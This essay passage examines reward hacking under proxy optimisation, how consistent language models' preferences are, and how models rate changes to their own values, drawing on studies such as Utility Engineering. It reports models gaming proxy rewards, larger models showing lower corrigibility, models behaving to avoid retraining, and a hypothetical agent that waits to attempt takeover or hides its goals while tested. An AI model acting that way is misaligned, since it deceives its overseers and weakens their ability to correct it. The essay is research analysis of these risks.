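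Optimising a proxy can also produce curves other than a rise and fall in true reward. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) explains that a proxy that is always five points too high still ranks every answer correctly, so using it to pick the best answers does no harm. The same paper cites 2025 work by Khalaf and colleagues on cases where true reward only improves, falls immediately, or falls and then recovers. The outcome depends on whether the proxy's errors favour the answers that optimisation finds.

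Training on a proxy may also never raise the true reward. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a legal reasoning model trained on a proxy that rewarded surface features such as citations and legal jargon. Over about 15,000 scored answers, the proxy reward rose from −0.5 to 1.7, while the true reward stayed near zero. In the second half of training, the proxy reward averaged 1.02 and the true reward averaged 0.03. With the untrained model as the default, the retained share was roughly zero, even though the proxy was not a sharp objective.

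One proposed defence is to train a system against a set of plausible proxies instead of a single one. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) does this with proxies that are all sufficiently correlated with the true reward. This should help if the proxies have different errors, but less if they all share the same error.

These experiments partly support both sides of the dispute. Learned proxies are often good enough to improve a model's answers, as Grace would predict, but optimising them too hard can undo the improvement, as her critics would predict. However, the experiments concern the objective that developers use to select or train a model. A model rewarded for citations may come to value citations, value something else that went with them in training, or merely have a habit of citing cases. Researchers have to give the model choices to find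 out what it favours.

### How consistent models' preferences are

In the largest of these tests among the sources here, *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) made 23 language models choose between pairs of outcomes. The 500 outcomes ranged from receiving a pet parrot to AIs gaining the legal right to own property. The paper asked each question in both orders, because a model may favour whichever option comes first. It then fitted a utility function to each model's answers, treating each outcome's utility as a bell curve to allow for inconsistent replies.

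Larger models had more consistent preferences. They were less likely to prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. Random answers would produce such a cycle in a quarter of all triples, but the largest models produced one in less than 1%. Larger models also valued a gamble closer to the average value of its possible results. The switching test for retained share assumes that a model values gambles this way, so the test is more meaningful for larger models.

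Mazeika and colleagues also asked models open-ended questions, such as which painting from a certain museum they would save from a fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. The fitted utilities therefore predict many of the models' answers, but the models often choose an option with lower utility, which a maximiser of those utilities would never do.

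A consistent ranking can belong to a sharp objective or a tolerant one. The paperclip agent that accepts only exact clips is perfectly consistent. Better evidence comes from questions about quantities, where the models' utilities often closely fitted

$$U(N) = a \ln N + b$$

for N units of some good. On this curve, going from 10 units to 20 adds as much value as going from 1,000 to 2,000. With one unit as the default and 1,000 as the best attainable outcome, 100 units have a retained share of 0.67. For an agent that values every unit equally, the share would be about 0.10. The fitted curve has no cliff, so in this respect the models look tolerant. But it has no upper limit either, and the questions concerned amounts of a good, which are different from small departures from an exact specification.

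Using the same method, the researchers found values that developers surely didn't intend. The choices made by GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, implied that it valued one life in Japan about as much as ten in the United States. The model may deny preferring one country's people to another's when asked directly. The preference appeared only when the researchers combined many of its separate choices, which is another reason not to rely on ordinary conversation to learn what a model values.

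### How models regard changes to their values

Mazeika and colleagues also tested how models rate a future in which their own preferences have changed. They took pairs of outcomes where a model preferred the first, and described a future in which it would prefer the second. They defined the severity of this reversal as the difference between the utilities the model currently assigns to the two outcomes. They measured the correlation between a reversal's severity and the utility the model assigned to the future containing it. A strongly negative correlation means the model dislikes large reversals more than small ones, and they count this as low corrigibility.

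By this measure, corrigibility fell as models got larger. Mazeika and colleagues add that this result doesn't show that current models actively resist changes to their values.

The measure also doesn't distinguish sharp objectives from tolerant ones, because a correlation reflects how closely two things move together but not how much one changes when the other does. The table shows how three hypothetical models might rate the same reversals.

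| Severity of reversal | Mild model | Strict model | Absolute model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.01 | −1 | −10 |
| 0.5 | −0.05 | −5 | −10 |
| 1.0 | −0.10 | −10 | −10 |

The mild and strict models both have a correlation of −1, although the strict one rates every reversal as a hundred times worse. The absolute model rates every change as equally bad, as an agent with a sharp objective would. Because its ratings don't vary, its correlation is undefined, and a little random noise would put it near zero, making the model look more corrigible than the mild one. To tell the three apart, a tester would need to know how much each model would give up to prevent a small change.

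Some models have behaved in ways that seem meant to avoid retraining, but researchers disagree about whether those models were protecting their values.

In the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, Anthropic says that imperfect training could leave a model with mistaken values without the model knowing. It therefore asks Claude not to resist retraining or shutdown by illegitimate means such as deception or sabotage, even when Claude is confident that it is right. Claude may object openly and may refuse to help with something it considers seriously wrong. In a 2025 version of its Model Spec, OpenAI tells models not to adopt self-preservation or avoiding shutdown as goals of their own.

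Anthropic wants Claude both to have good values and to accept oversight, so that each protects people if the other fails. Harms would advise against combining the two, because he expects a model to defend whatever crude version of ethics it has learned. If the test of small value changes showed that a model trained on both goals gave up nothing to keep a slightly wrong value, there would be less reason to share Harms's worry about that model.

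### Whether the theory fits language models

On one reading, today's models don't have sharp objectives, so theorems about maximisers don't describe them. One essayist argues that a model's values depend on context. Its aims may change from one conversation to the next, so it may never pursue one long enough to carry out a plan against people. The essayist supports this by counting possible utility functions. With three outcomes, each scored 0 or 1, there are eight. If the scores can differ between two contexts, there are 64, and only eight of those give the same scores in both. With realistic numbers of outcomes and contexts, fixed values are a tiny fraction of the possibilities.

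We can't learn which possibilities training favours by counting them. The same problem arose in estimating how likely a bad proxy is. A goal that depends on context can also be sharp. For example, a controller might accept only 30.00 mm clips on weekdays and only 30.05 mm clips at weekends. Each day it would place no value on a clip that was even slightly the wrong size, and on a Friday it might try to stop the weekend's production of 30.05 mm clips.

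Other critics doubt that expected utility theory describes any real agent well, since none has the resources to calculate the best option every time. Even after a long period of evolution, animals don't behave like maximisers. Defenders reply that the theory is still the best available and that nobody should ignore its predictions just because it is incomplete.

A sharper complaint is that when a model proves hard to steer, some theorists say they predicted it, but when somebody finds an ordinary cause and an easy fix, the same theorists say the theory was only ever about far more capable systems. If the theory is compatible with both results, neither can count as support for it.

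On the other reading, more capable systems may acquire the objectives the theory describes. Mazeika and colleagues found trends in larger models that run in the direction the theory would predict. But these are trends in the models' stated preferences, which can become more consistent without becoming more sharply specified.

The fact that no language model has tried to take over the world is weak evidence for the first reading. Under the threshold formula, even an agent that places no value on its present situation does nothing while its chance of success is too low to make trying worthwhile. A weak agent with a sharp objective could therefore behave just like a harmless agent. More capable models may be just as hard to tell apart if, as Gillen warned, they know when somebody is testing them.

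The two readings predict different results for the switching test. If the second is right, more capable models should give up a near miss for a smaller chance of an exact result, at least in situations they can't tell apart from real work. If the switching point stays high as models improve, greater consistency is only making their tolerance of near misses more reliable.
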